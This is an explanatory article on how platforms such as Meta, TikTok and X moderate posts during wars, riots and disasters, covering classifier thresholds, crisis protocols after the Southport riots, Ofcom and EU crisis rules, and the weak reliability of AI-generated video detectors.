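# Automated content moderation in fast-moving crises, when the facts are not yet known

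## How platforms decide about a post, and what changes in a crisis

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and acting on those that break them. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions because no workforce could look at everything. Users of Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People write the rules and handle the small number of remaining posts, mostly doubtful ones.

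Wars, terrorist attacks, riots and natural disasters put particular strain on this arrangement. Within minutes of an explosion, people may post thousands of videos said to show it. Some are genuine, some show an explosion from years ago, and some are AI-generated. What a platform should do with such a video often depends on ground truth, meaning the settled facts needed to check the decision. In a crisis, those facts tend to be established after the decision, if at all. The platform therefore risks removing a true record of events, possibly the only one, or leaving up a dangerous falsehood that may reach millions of people.

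### The path of a single post

Meta's moderation system has the fullest public description, largely because of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews a small number of Meta's decisions and publishes the company's answers to its questions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. Other large platforms, including TikTok, also combine automation with human reviewers, though the details vary.

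When someone uploads a video of a burning apartment block, software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that is the same, or nearly so, for copies of the same footage. It then compares the code with a matching bank, which stores fingerprints of items someone has already ruled on. Each bank has an instruction, such as removing every match or covering it with a warning, which the system applies at once. The platform must set the threshold for a match carefully. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. The system misses the screenshot if matching is too strict and removes the accurate headline if it is too loose.

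A matching bank also repeats a person's mistake across many posts. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how a reviewer at Meta wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, after which the software removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

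The video of the burning building is new, so it matches nothing and passes to the classifiers. A classifier is a model trained on many past human decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. A platform runs different classifiers for hate speech, graphic violence, incitement and other violations. Each produces a classifier score, which can be written as a number between 0 and 1. Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 break the rule.

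A score is only a prediction, and at Meta a separate system turns it into an action. The simplest method is to set a threshold, a score above which the system acts without human review. For example, a platform might remove every post that scores above 0.95, send those between 0.60 and 0.95 to human reviewers, and leave the rest alone (these numbers are invented). Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same arrangement without giving numbers. The system removes a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain and sends it to human reviewers when it is less certain.

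The video, with an estimated 0.7 probability of breaking the rules, joins the review queue. Meta orders this queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and the likelihood of a violation, rather than by arrival time, because a post does harm when people see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from waiting as the probability of a violation multiplied by the views the post collects before a reviewer reaches it. A video at 0.7 that gains 100,000 views in the queue therefore adds an expected 70,000 views of violating content, while a post at 0.9 that gains 500 views adds 450. Reducing this total lowers prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content that breaks the rules.

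Platforms escalate some posts, which means moving them from the ordinary queue to specialists with more context and authority. Only these specialists can apply certain rules and labels. Outside the United States, Meta instead sends suspected misinformation to independent fact-checkers, whose verdict can result in a label and reduced reach for the post.

User reports go through the same system. Meta lets software settle the reports it can analyse by itself, so a person may never review them. Users can appeal the removal of their own post or a decision to leave up a post they reported. Some of these disputes go on to the Oversight Board. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the platforms. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, over posts left up as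 well as posts taken down, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

At each of these points, the platform can choose from actions that range from mild to severe. It can leave the post up unchanged. It can add a label, a line of text informing viewers, for instance, that AI produced the picture. It can cover the image with a warning screen until the viewer chooses to see it, and may block anyone under 18 from viewing it. It can demote the post, which means showing it to fewer people. Or it can remove the post for everyone, often with a penalty to the account, so repeated automatic mistakes can get an account disabled.

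### Authenticity, rules and harm

People arguing about a video in a crisis tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the footage is authentic, whether the post breaks a rule, and whether it will cause harm. The answers to these questions can occur in any combination.

Footage is authentic if a camera recorded it and it shows the event, place and time the post claims. A video can meet the first condition but not the second. In March 2025, days after the Philippines handed its former president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court, a Facebook user shared real footage of a protest in Serbia with added chants of "Duterte" and a caption that placed the scene in the Netherlands, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision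 to leave the post up but held that it needed a label.

Authentic footage can still break a platform's rules. In October 2022 a page devoted to alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of soldiers pulling Armenian prisoners from rubble, some of them injured, their faces visible. Meta forbids posts that reveal the identity of a prisoner of war, even posts that condemn the captors, because identified prisoners and their families can face ostracism or reprisals. Meta's staff treated the footage as real and relied on the uniforms to establish who the prisoners were. The video broke the rule only because it was real, since a staged scene with actors would not have exposed any prisoners. Meta's specialists still kept it up, behind a warning screen, under an exception for newsworthy posts. The Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023) upheld that choice because the public interest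 in possible mistreatment outweighed the risk to the men shown.

Ordinary moderation would probably never have found this post, which had fewer than 100 views and no user reports. Meta's security team saw the same video on Twitter and went looking for it. The specialists then added it to a matching bank so that every copy would carry the warning screen, but this failed because of technical and human errors, and staff had to complete the work manually about a month later.

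A complete fabrication can be within a platform's rules. On 15 June 2025, two days into the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted a video of smoking ruins, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The news agency AFP had identified a nearly identical clip as AI-generated, and implausible white birds flew across the scene. The post drew more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported it nine times, but Meta's software never ranked it high enough for human review. A classifier queued it for fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but none of them reviewed it. One of the six users appealed to the Board.

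Meta then confirmed that the video broke no rule requiring removal, because the company removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. In March 2026 the Board agreed, but ruled that Meta should have attached its "High Risk AI" label, which marks AI-made content likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

The Board's members disagreed about harm. Some thought Meta's definition was too narrow, since a fake that leads to no attack can still deprive people of the reliable information they need to hold governments to account. These members also wanted Meta to demote the video, because its labels do not by themselves reduce a post's reach. The whole Board objected to how Meta reached its conclusion. Meta had offered no assessment of the possible harm and had relied on its outside partners not having flagged the video. That is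 weak evidence that the video was harmless, especially since many of those partners had told the Board that Meta was responding to them less than before.

Meta eventually removed the video for an unrelated reason. The Board's questions prompted Meta to investigate the page, where it found misrepresented identities and artificially inflated engagement. It disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video.

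### What a crisis changes

The most obvious change in a crisis is the volume of posts, and the Oversight Board warns that the influx from a region in conflict raises the risk of enforcement errors. The mix of posts also changes. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about a third, from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are averages over the whole world and a whole quarter, so the increase was presumably much steeper close to the fighting.

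Posts about a new event also differ from the posts a classifier learned from. Suppose that in ordinary times 1,000 posts a day score 0.8 on a classifier for glorified violence, and 800 of them break the rule. After a bombing, witnesses upload another 1,000 videos with the same blood, screams and weapons. These also score 0.8, but only 200 break the rule, so violations now make up only half of the posts with that score. To correct the model, people have to make new decisions about the new material, and until they do, the scores are miscalibrated and nobody can measure precisely by how much. Meta's crisis protocol, a written plan for temporarily changing rules, staffing or systems, had covered Israel since the attacks of 7 October 2023, and Meta extended it to Iran at the start of the June 2025 war. The company told the Oversight Board that the protocol did not change automated moderation during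 the war, and that the existing models and thresholds stayed in use.

Human review capacity does not grow as fast. The Haifa and Duterte videos both reached the fact-checkers' queue and stayed there, and Meta acknowledges that it routinely flags more content than its fact-checkers can review. During the Israel–Iran war, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel but none in Iran.

Meanwhile, facts become harder to get, because reporters may be unable to reach the scene and governments may cut the internet. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, told the Board that blackouts during the war left an information gap that misleading AI-generated footage could quickly fill. A blackout also hinders the people best placed to refute a fake, the residents of the street it supposedly shows. With other sources scarce, wrongly removing a post does more harm than it would in peacetime. According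 to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the Board stressed in another decision the need to preserve posts that document possible abuses where journalists have little access.

Official accounts are not a reliable substitute for verified facts in a war, because the officials are parties to it. During the same conflict, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely AI-generated, although the prison had been struck.

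That video and the Haifa one illustrate two kinds of uncertainty that call for different handling. Anyone in Haifa could see that the city was still standing, so the open question was how soon a correction would follow the post. Temporary measures, such as demoting a post, make sense when the facts will soon be clear, provided that someone then acts on them. In the Haifa case, Meta's specialists looked at the post only after the Board had taken it up, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

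The origin of the Evin video may never be settled. The strike happened, but the verdict on the footage is only "likely", and without the original file or the person who made it, there may be no more evidence to find. Waiting does not help in such a case, so a platform has to decide what to do based on a probability. People with something to hide can also exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as fabricated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The Board observed both fakes passed off as real and real footage denounced as fake during the protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president.

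### Who does the work at the end of 2026

Matching banks and classifiers still do most of the moderation. Automated systems took down 178.0 million of the 184.0 million videos that TikTok removed in the first quarter of 2026, and the company reinstated 8.8 million, according to IT-Online. Large language models, which can weigh a post against the written text of a rule, now work alongside the older classifiers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of all content review by June at Meta, which is cutting back its human contractors. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company reserves the most complex and consequential decisions for people. Fact-checkers still rate posts for Meta outside the United States, but inside the country Meta has turned to volunteers who write community notes.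 These corrections appear only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

### The two errors

All of these systems and people can make two kinds of mistake. They can take down a post that was authentic or within the rules (a false removal), or fail to act on one when they should have (a missed post), as when the Haifa video spread without its label. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes a false removal of its own in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* TikTok removed a video meant to encourage critical thinking after an automated system flagged it for "violent and criminal behaviour", then rejected the charity's appeal.

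For a given set of scores, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the bombing example, 2,000 posts share a score of 0.8, and half of them break the rule. A threshold of 0.75 results in 1,000 false removals because the system removes all the posts, while a threshold of 0.85 results in 1,000 missed violations because it removes none. Only better information about the individual posts can reduce both errors at once, and that information is scarce in the first hours.

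Meta publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. It estimated precision on Facebook at about 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was taken against a post that had broken no rule. Precision does not count rule-breaking posts that Meta missed, and a worldwide average can hide a much worse week in one country.

Wrongful removals and missed posts also differ in who is likely to notice them. A person whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, although a witness behind an internet blackout may not learn of the removal for days. A missed post stays up at least until a stranger reports it and someone reads the report.

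## Deciding that a crisis has begun and when it is over

A platform's emergency measures take effect only after someone there decides that an emergency exists. A crisis protocol sets out in advance which warning signs staff watch, who can act on them, what changes when they do, and under what conditions the platform returns to normal. Staff must decide whether to activate the protocol before they know how events will turn out, much as they must rule on a single video before anyone has verified it. For example, on the first evening after a stabbing, it is hard to tell whether it will set off a week of riots.

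### How Meta switches to emergency operation

Meta introduced its Crisis Policy Protocol in 2022, following a recommendation from the Oversight Board and consultations with more than 50 outside experts in fields such as conflict prevention and human rights. According to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), the protocol covers changes to both rules and products when there is a risk of imminent harm on or off Meta's platforms. Meta has a list of conditions for activating the protocol, but even when they are met, staff decide case by case whether to activate it.

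Alongside the protocol, Meta can designate a city or country a Temporary High-Risk Location, where it proactively monitors posts for incitement and applies extra restrictions. When Meta designated the United Kingdom in August 2024, it removed all calls to bring weapons anywhere in the country or to force entry into high-risk places. Meta then had to remove a post urging people to bring knives to a protest even if the post named no one to attack. Meta can also open an Integrity Product Operations Center, which brings together specialists from across the company to respond to problems in real time.

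A separate Crisis Assessment Framework governs staffing and operations. After an outside event such as a military clash, an operations team checks whether reports from users or regulators have risen, whether the usual monitoring tools can follow the new content, and whether ordinary enforcement is becoming slow or inaccurate. Meta launched an updated version of the framework in the summer of 2024 and used it during the protests in Türkiye in March 2025 and the conflict between India and Pakistan that May. The company says the assessment's result matches a designation under the main protocol in nearly all cases.

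Most of these internal signals come late. User reports rise only after people have seen the posts, and enforcement slows only once the queue is too long. Reports can also stay low in a closed group whose members all agree with a call to riot. Outside events give earlier warning, but most never turn into a crisis.

### The Southport riots

The British riots of 2024 showed how slowly Meta's arrangement could work. This timeline follows the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025).

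| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | A British 17-year-old kills three girls and injures ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport. Police arrest him immediately. Within hours, social media users are spreading a false name and the claim that he is a Muslim asylum seeker who arrived by boat. |
| 30 July | Police dispute the rumours at noon. Riots begin, and a group attacks a mosque with bricks and petrol bombs. |
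| 31 July | One Facebook user calls for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live. Another reposts an image of Muslim men chasing a toddler. |
| 1 August | A judge lifts the attacker's anonymity to calm the disorder, without immediate success. |
| 4 August | A Facebook user reshares an image advertising a gathering in Newcastle on 10 August. |
| 6 August | Meta designates the UK a Temporary High-Risk Location. |
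| 7 August | The riots end. |
| 20 August | Meta's designation ends. |

Protests took place in 28 cities and towns, and many became riots. The injured included more than 100 police officers. The disinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones, whose analysis the Board cites, found that by 30 July, posts on X stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner had received at least 27 million impressions. Posts denouncing the speculation had received more than 13 million.

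The police contradicted the rumour within about a day, which is quick for a crisis. This gave fact-checkers an official statement to work from, and they rated several posts containing the false name as false. Meta labelled and demoted those posts and stopped recommending them, by its own account within hours of their appearance. These were ordinary tools that did not depend on the crisis protocol. The Board could not establish what share of the false posts the fact-checkers had reached.

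Meta did worse with posts that encouraged violence. Users reported the three Facebook posts in the timeline, but Meta's automated tools classified none of them as breaking a rule. When the users appealed, automated systems confirmed the result. No one at Meta reviewed the posts until the Board selected the cases. The company then removed the written call to smash mosques but stood by its decision to leave up the two images, both probably AI-generated.

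The image advertising the Newcastle gathering showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the caption "Here we go again". Meta interpreted it as a call to attend a protest, with no threat or target. The other image showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, running after a crying child in front of the Houses of Parliament. Meta took it as a reference to the man or men wrongly rumoured to have carried out the stabbing, and its rules at the time allowed accusations against specific people.

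In April 2025 the Board ruled that all three posts should have been removed. It held that the first image, coming after days of attacks on mosques and on hotels housing asylum seekers, clearly invited people to continue the attacks at a stated time and place. The Board read the second image as an accusation against Muslims in general because it was set in London, showed four attackers when there had been only one in Southport, and included a plane flying towards Big Ben.

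The Board also criticised Meta for taking almost a week to designate the country, and argued that the protocol would have been more useful in the first hours and days. That is plausible, but an earlier designation alone would probably not have caught these three posts. The written one already broke Meta's ordinary rule on threats, and neither image called for weapons or forced entry. Two of the posts had more than 1,000 views and the third had fewer, which is a small audience by Facebook's standards, so a review queue that prioritises fast-spreading posts would have ranked them low. Human review might not have been enough either, since Meta's own experts cleared both images, and reviewers needed to be told what such images meant that week.

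The Board made two recommendations that address these problems. It asked Meta to identify core criteria that would immediately activate the protocol, in place of a list that may or may not lead to activation. It also asked that in-house specialists examine posts likely to lead to imminent violence and send temporary guidance, including on images, to the much larger group of ordinary reviewers. Meta agreed only to assess the feasibility of the first, saying that it had to balance quick responses with principled activation. It accepted the second in part, saying that the Crisis Assessment Framework already provided for this kind of escalation and guidance. But Meta had launched the updated framework in the same summer as the riots, and no person reviewed any of the three posts at that time.

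### Ofcom's crisis measures

Southport also influenced Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. In June 2026 Ofcom announced that it would add crisis measures to its codes of practice, which set out steps that platforms can take to meet their legal duties. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional situation that seriously endangers the public in the UK. The situation must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to lead to, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children on the service. A local disturbance can qualify, as can an overseas event that endangers the public in the UK.

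The measures apply to large services with at least a medium risk of hosting terrorist content, hate, threats and harassment, or foreign interference. They also apply to services of any size where that risk is high. Ofcom included small services because material often starts on them and then moves to larger ones. Similar measures cover abuse, hate and violent content on services that children are likely to use.

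Each platform chooses its own indicators of a crisis and monitors them regularly. Ofcom suggests using information from the police, civil emergency bodies, charities, news reports and other platforms, and watching for a rise in complaints or rule-breaking posts. When a platform concludes that a crisis is occurring or likely, it should deploy a response team as soon as reasonably practicable, including people senior enough to make decisions quickly. The team might move moderators to the affected content, issue new guidance, search for keywords, or have reviewers look through trending posts. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them.

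When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if sooner, the platform should record its main decisions and assess whether the protocol worked. It need not publish this post-crisis analysis, but Ofcom can ask for it. These measures are inexpensive for a big company. Ofcom's highest estimates add up to about £47,000 for a large service to prepare a protocol, train a team, open a police channel and analyse one crisis. The total excludes the cost of taking moderators away from other work.

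Several organisations, including Full Fact, asked Ofcom to extend the definition to environmental disasters and pandemics, and to cover misinformation. Ofcom refused because the Online Safety Act limits its codes to duties concerning illegal content and content harmful to children. The measures do not cover a false claim that breaks no law, or a flood unless it is connected to a surge in such content. A fake like the Haifa video could therefore spread widely without meeting the definition. The false name in Southport is a borderline case. Sharing it while believing it was true was not in itself a crime, but a platform could have treated the rumour as a warning sign of the threats and incitement that followed.

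It was unclear in early December 2026 whether the crisis measures had come into force. The government laid Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) before Parliament on 18 June. If neither House objects during a 40-day scrutiny period, Ofcom can issue the amendments, which take effect 21 days later. A parallel amendment on intimate images, laid on 1 June, took effect on 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice* (2026). At that pace the crisis measures would have taken effect in the autumn, but there is no clear public record that Ofcom has issued them. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), announced a further package on 16 November, mainly on child sexual abuse and terrorist material.

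Even when the measures are in force, a company may meet its duties in another way, although following the codes gives it a recognised route to compliance (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*).

### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

Under Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to respond to a crisis. It can do this only if the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recommends it. The platforms must then assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures of their own choosing against any such contribution, and report back to the Commission.

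The EU's Digital Services Act defines a crisis more broadly than Ofcom does. Its definition covers extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, and does not require a rise in illegal content. The Act's preamble mentions armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. A decision can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more if the regulators recommend it.

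Legislators added the mechanism late in the negotiations, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, joined allied organisations in objecting that the proposal would let the Commission declare an emergency and restrict speech on its own authority. The regulators' role and the time limit in the final text partly address that objection.

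In practice the Commission has preferred its ordinary powers. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, it sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok. The board of regulators that must recommend a crisis decision did not start work until February 2024. By mid-2025 the Commission had adopted no decision under Article 36, so there was no evidence of how quickly the two bodies could agree on one. A procedure that requires two institutions to act seems better suited to a long war or a pandemic than to the first night of a riot.

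### Police and government channels

Ofcom argues for a police channel on the grounds that officers may know about a developing threat before it is visible on a platform, and that a fixed point of contact saves time. The objection is that police can also use the channel to ask for lawful speech to be taken down. A company that refuses such a request during a riot risks blame for whatever happens next, so an informal request can work almost like an order. Since no court has ruled on the post, the person who wrote it has no judgment to challenge.

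The concern has some basis in experience. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a track of drill, a style of rap, and Meta removed it as a veiled threat. In 2022 the Oversight Board overturned the removal for lack of evidence that the track contained a threat. The Board also found that the force had sent platforms and streaming services 286 requests in one year to review or remove drill music, 255 of which led to removals. The police made these requests in ordinary times, when companies had more opportunity to refuse than they would in a crisis.

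In the consultation on Ofcom's measures, some respondents feared that they would give the regulator or the government emergency powers. Ofcom replied that each platform decides for itself whether a crisis exists, and that the measures do not prescribe how it should moderate posts. The stated purpose of the measures' communication channel is to pass on urgent information. Antoniou finds no mechanism by which Ofcom could formally declare a crisis.

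Ministers still have some influence. If the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to public safety, public health or national security, they can direct Ofcom to make platforms state publicly what they are doing about it. A platform should consider such a notice when deciding whether a crisis exists. The notice does not oblige it to declare one, but a company that has just had to explain its response in public will find it hard to conclude that nothing is wrong.

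Ofcom's replies deal better with the law than with informal pressure. The draft text provides for a channel between the police and platforms on matters related to the crisis, but sets no limit on what the police may ask for. Platforms may record their dealings with the authorities in the post-crisis analysis, but they do not have to, and the public may never see that analysis. Publishing the requests afterwards would not slow the channel down, and outsiders could then check how the police had used it.

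### Late activation, false alarms and emergencies that linger

The automatic triggers proposed by the Board would reduce delay but also produce false alarms, because serious crises are rare. Suppose 200 violent attacks a year prompt a surge of rumours on a platform, and four of them lead to riots. A trigger that catches all four and also fires on a tenth of the other 196 would activate the protocol about 24 times, and only one activation in six would precede a riot. Waiting for a second sign, such as posts naming a time and place to gather, might remove most of the false alarms. In Southport, where riots began the day after the attack, even that short wait could have used up the warning time.

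How much a false alarm matters depends on what the platform does in response. If it calls in extra reviewers, briefs them on local events and searches for a few keywords, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If it bans more kinds of speech or lets software remove posts on weaker evidence, users lose posts that should have stayed up. It therefore makes sense to add staff as soon as simple criteria are met, but to have named people decide separately whether to make the rules stricter. This would address much of the Board's concern about delay and still let Meta deliberate, as it wants to.

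Ofcom accepts that some platforms may put speed before accuracy and wrongly remove political, religious or journalistic posts. It considers a higher risk of such errors likely to be proportionate because crises are infrequent and the danger to the public is serious. But the errors would happen when people most need reports from the scene, so the infrequency of crises is only partly reassuring. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom on misinformation, warned in October that overreaction may be an even greater threat than misinformation.

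Ending a crisis is hard because the incentives favour leaving the measures in place. Everyone can see the mistake if staff lift them and violence returns, whereas keeping them too long harms scattered users who may not know why their posts vanished. Meta kept its British designation for two weeks, although the riots had stopped on its second day. The gathering advertised for 10 August was a reason to keep it for at least part of that time. The company's response to the war in Gaza lasted much longer. It lowered its removal thresholds in October 2023 and had not restored them by December, and its crisis protocol for Israel was still active in June 2025, about 20 months after it began.

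A fixed end date means that anyone who wants to continue emergency measures has to justify doing so. Ofcom's 90-day limit and the EU's three-month limit both serve this purpose, but Ofcom's is looser than it appears. In its explanatory statement, Ofcom says that crisis protocols should end after 90 days at the latest, and that platforms should handle longer situations by adjusting their normal operations. But the draft amendments require only the post-crisis analysis at that point, so a platform could complete the analysis on day 90 and keep its emergency settings in place.

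## Estimating whether footage is authentic in the first hours

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 160 people died, most of them young children. Later investigations by the New York Times, Reuters and Bellingcat suggest that American forces fired the missiles, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. People were soon sharing a real video of a crowd outside the wrecked school, but others claimed it was an old clip from another country. Platforms had to decide what to do with the video on the first day, when they could at best estimate whether it was authentic.

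Estimating whether footage is authentic means checking separately whether a camera recorded it, whether it is new, and whether it shows the place and event in the caption. Even a perfect AI detector would clear real footage with a false caption, because nothing in the footage is artificial. On 8 March an account on X posted a video of a burning building and said it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. The video actually showed a fire at Glasgow's Central Station.

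### Evidence available within minutes

The quickest way to expose a false caption is to find an earlier copy of the footage. If the footage was online before the event, it cannot show the event. In New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School*, a journalist who verified the Minab video describes this search as the first step. She took screenshots from several points in the video and ran them through image search engines. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, traced footage of a supposed wartime explosion to a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China. A platform can automate this check by comparing the fingerprint of a new upload with those of older posts.

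Failing to find an earlier copy of a video proves much less than finding one, since genuine new videos have no earlier copies either. Chatbots sometimes treat a missing copy as evidence of fakery. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which GPT-5 labelled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated. One of its reasons was that it had found no copy in reputable news outlets.

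Some files carry evidence of their origin. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA Content Credentials. A watermark is a mark, sometimes invisible, in the picture or sound itself. Google's image generators add an invisible one called SynthID. After the Minab strike, the Iranian embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Google's detection tool found the watermark, which confirmed that Google AI had made the image.

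A watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but its absence means little. Google's tool recognises only content from Google's own generators, and people can remove visible marks. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, used a free tool to remove the moving logo from 20 videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora. With the logo, Gemini recognised the videos as AI-made in every test. Without it, Gemini failed in 78% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Grok in 95%. A watermark also doesn't prove that an event was invented, because a blurred photograph of a real event may carry one if someone sharpened it with AI.

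Provenance data could also help show that a recording is real, but only if the camera records the data and the platform preserves and reads it. WITNESS and the Oversight Board have called for Meta to adopt the standard at scale.

A picture may also contain clues to where and when it was taken. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school* examined a photograph said to show a missile crash in Minab. Snow-capped mountains ruled out the hot southern coast, and a dental clinic's sign placed the scene in Zanjan, more than 1,300 kilometres away. Journalists at European broadcasters verified the genuine footage with the same kind of check. They found the school on satellite images, next to two Revolutionary Guard buildings with signs in Farsi, and compared the site with eyewitness videos. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy published the school's coordinates on the day of the strike.

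A close-up of rubble may offer no clues to where it was filmed, and a correct location does not prove that the event happened. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 16,056 fake clips by giving video generators the first frame of real footage from wars, disasters and other events. Such a fake can show a real street with the right buildings, but add an explosion that never occurred.

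Independent videos of an event from several angles make a fabrication less likely, and a large explosion in a city usually has many witnesses. Posts claimed in March 2026 that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, but no credible reports supported them, and the deck in the video did not match the real ship's. A system has to group copies together before counting videos, because a thousand reposts of one clip are still one piece of evidence. It also has to judge whether a clip is authentic separately from whether the event happened. Dubai's airport did suffer minor damage in the war, but DW's *Fact check* (2026) judged that a viral video of the terminal in flames was probably AI-generated. In the first minutes, or during an internet blackout, there may be only one genuine video of an event.

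A platform can also check the posting account instantly. Early in the war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. All the accounts were hacked, and their usernames had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war. A sudden change of name and subject is a good reason to examine an account's posts more closely, but it doesn't establish whether a particular video is real. Such accounts may also repost genuine footage, and a witness may be posting from an account opened that morning. Posting from an official account doesn't guarantee authenticity either, as the embassy's schoolbag image showed.

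### How much a detector's flag is worth

An AI detector is a classifier trained to separate generated images or videos from camera recordings. Some detectors look for faint statistical traces left by the generator, and others look for implausible motion or objects. Because a detector needs only the file, a platform can run it on every upload within seconds. But how often its flags are right cannot be calculated from its error rates alone.

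Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. The table shows what happens with 10,000 uploads.

| | 10% of uploads are fake | 2% of uploads are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Real items | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Fakes correctly flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Real items wrongly flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the base rate, the share of fakes among the uploads, differs. When fakes are rare, even a small error rate on the many real items can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the second case, a platform that removed every flagged item would take down 490 real items to catch 180 fakes.

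The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real item (90% versus 5%). At a base rate of 10%, the odds that an upload is fake are 1 to 9 before the flag and 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, after it. At 2%, they are 1 to 49 before and 18 to 49 after. In a crisis nobody knows the base rate, and it can differ greatly between, say, videos of missile strikes and videos of queues for petrol.

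More evidence changes the odds again. Suppose recently renamed accounts post 20% of fakes but only 1% of real items, so a fake is 20 times as likely as a real item to come from one. If a flagged video in the second column came from such an account, the probability that it is fake would rise from 27% to about 88%. Multiplying the odds by 20 is valid only if the flag and the renaming are independent signs. Two detectors that look for the same traces tend to make the same mistakes, so a flag from the second adds little.

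Actual detectors do much worse than 90% and 5% on the kind of material that circulates in a crisis. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, including footage of crime, disasters and war, after compressing the videos as social media apps do each time someone reposts a file. When they set the detectors to flag only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. The best detector at this setting initially ranked a fake above a real video 93% of the time, but five rounds of compression erased the traces it relied on and left it close to guessing.

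Liang and colleagues found a similar collapse with fake crisis footage. They re-encoded clips, halved their resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge. Models specially trained to recognise AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes on average before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. On clips that the researchers had only re-encoded, adding the badge cut the share caught from 29.9% to 14.0%.

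Still images are somewhat easier to judge, at least for the newest general-purpose models. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated as evidence of public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten dedicated detectors caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The chatbot model Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

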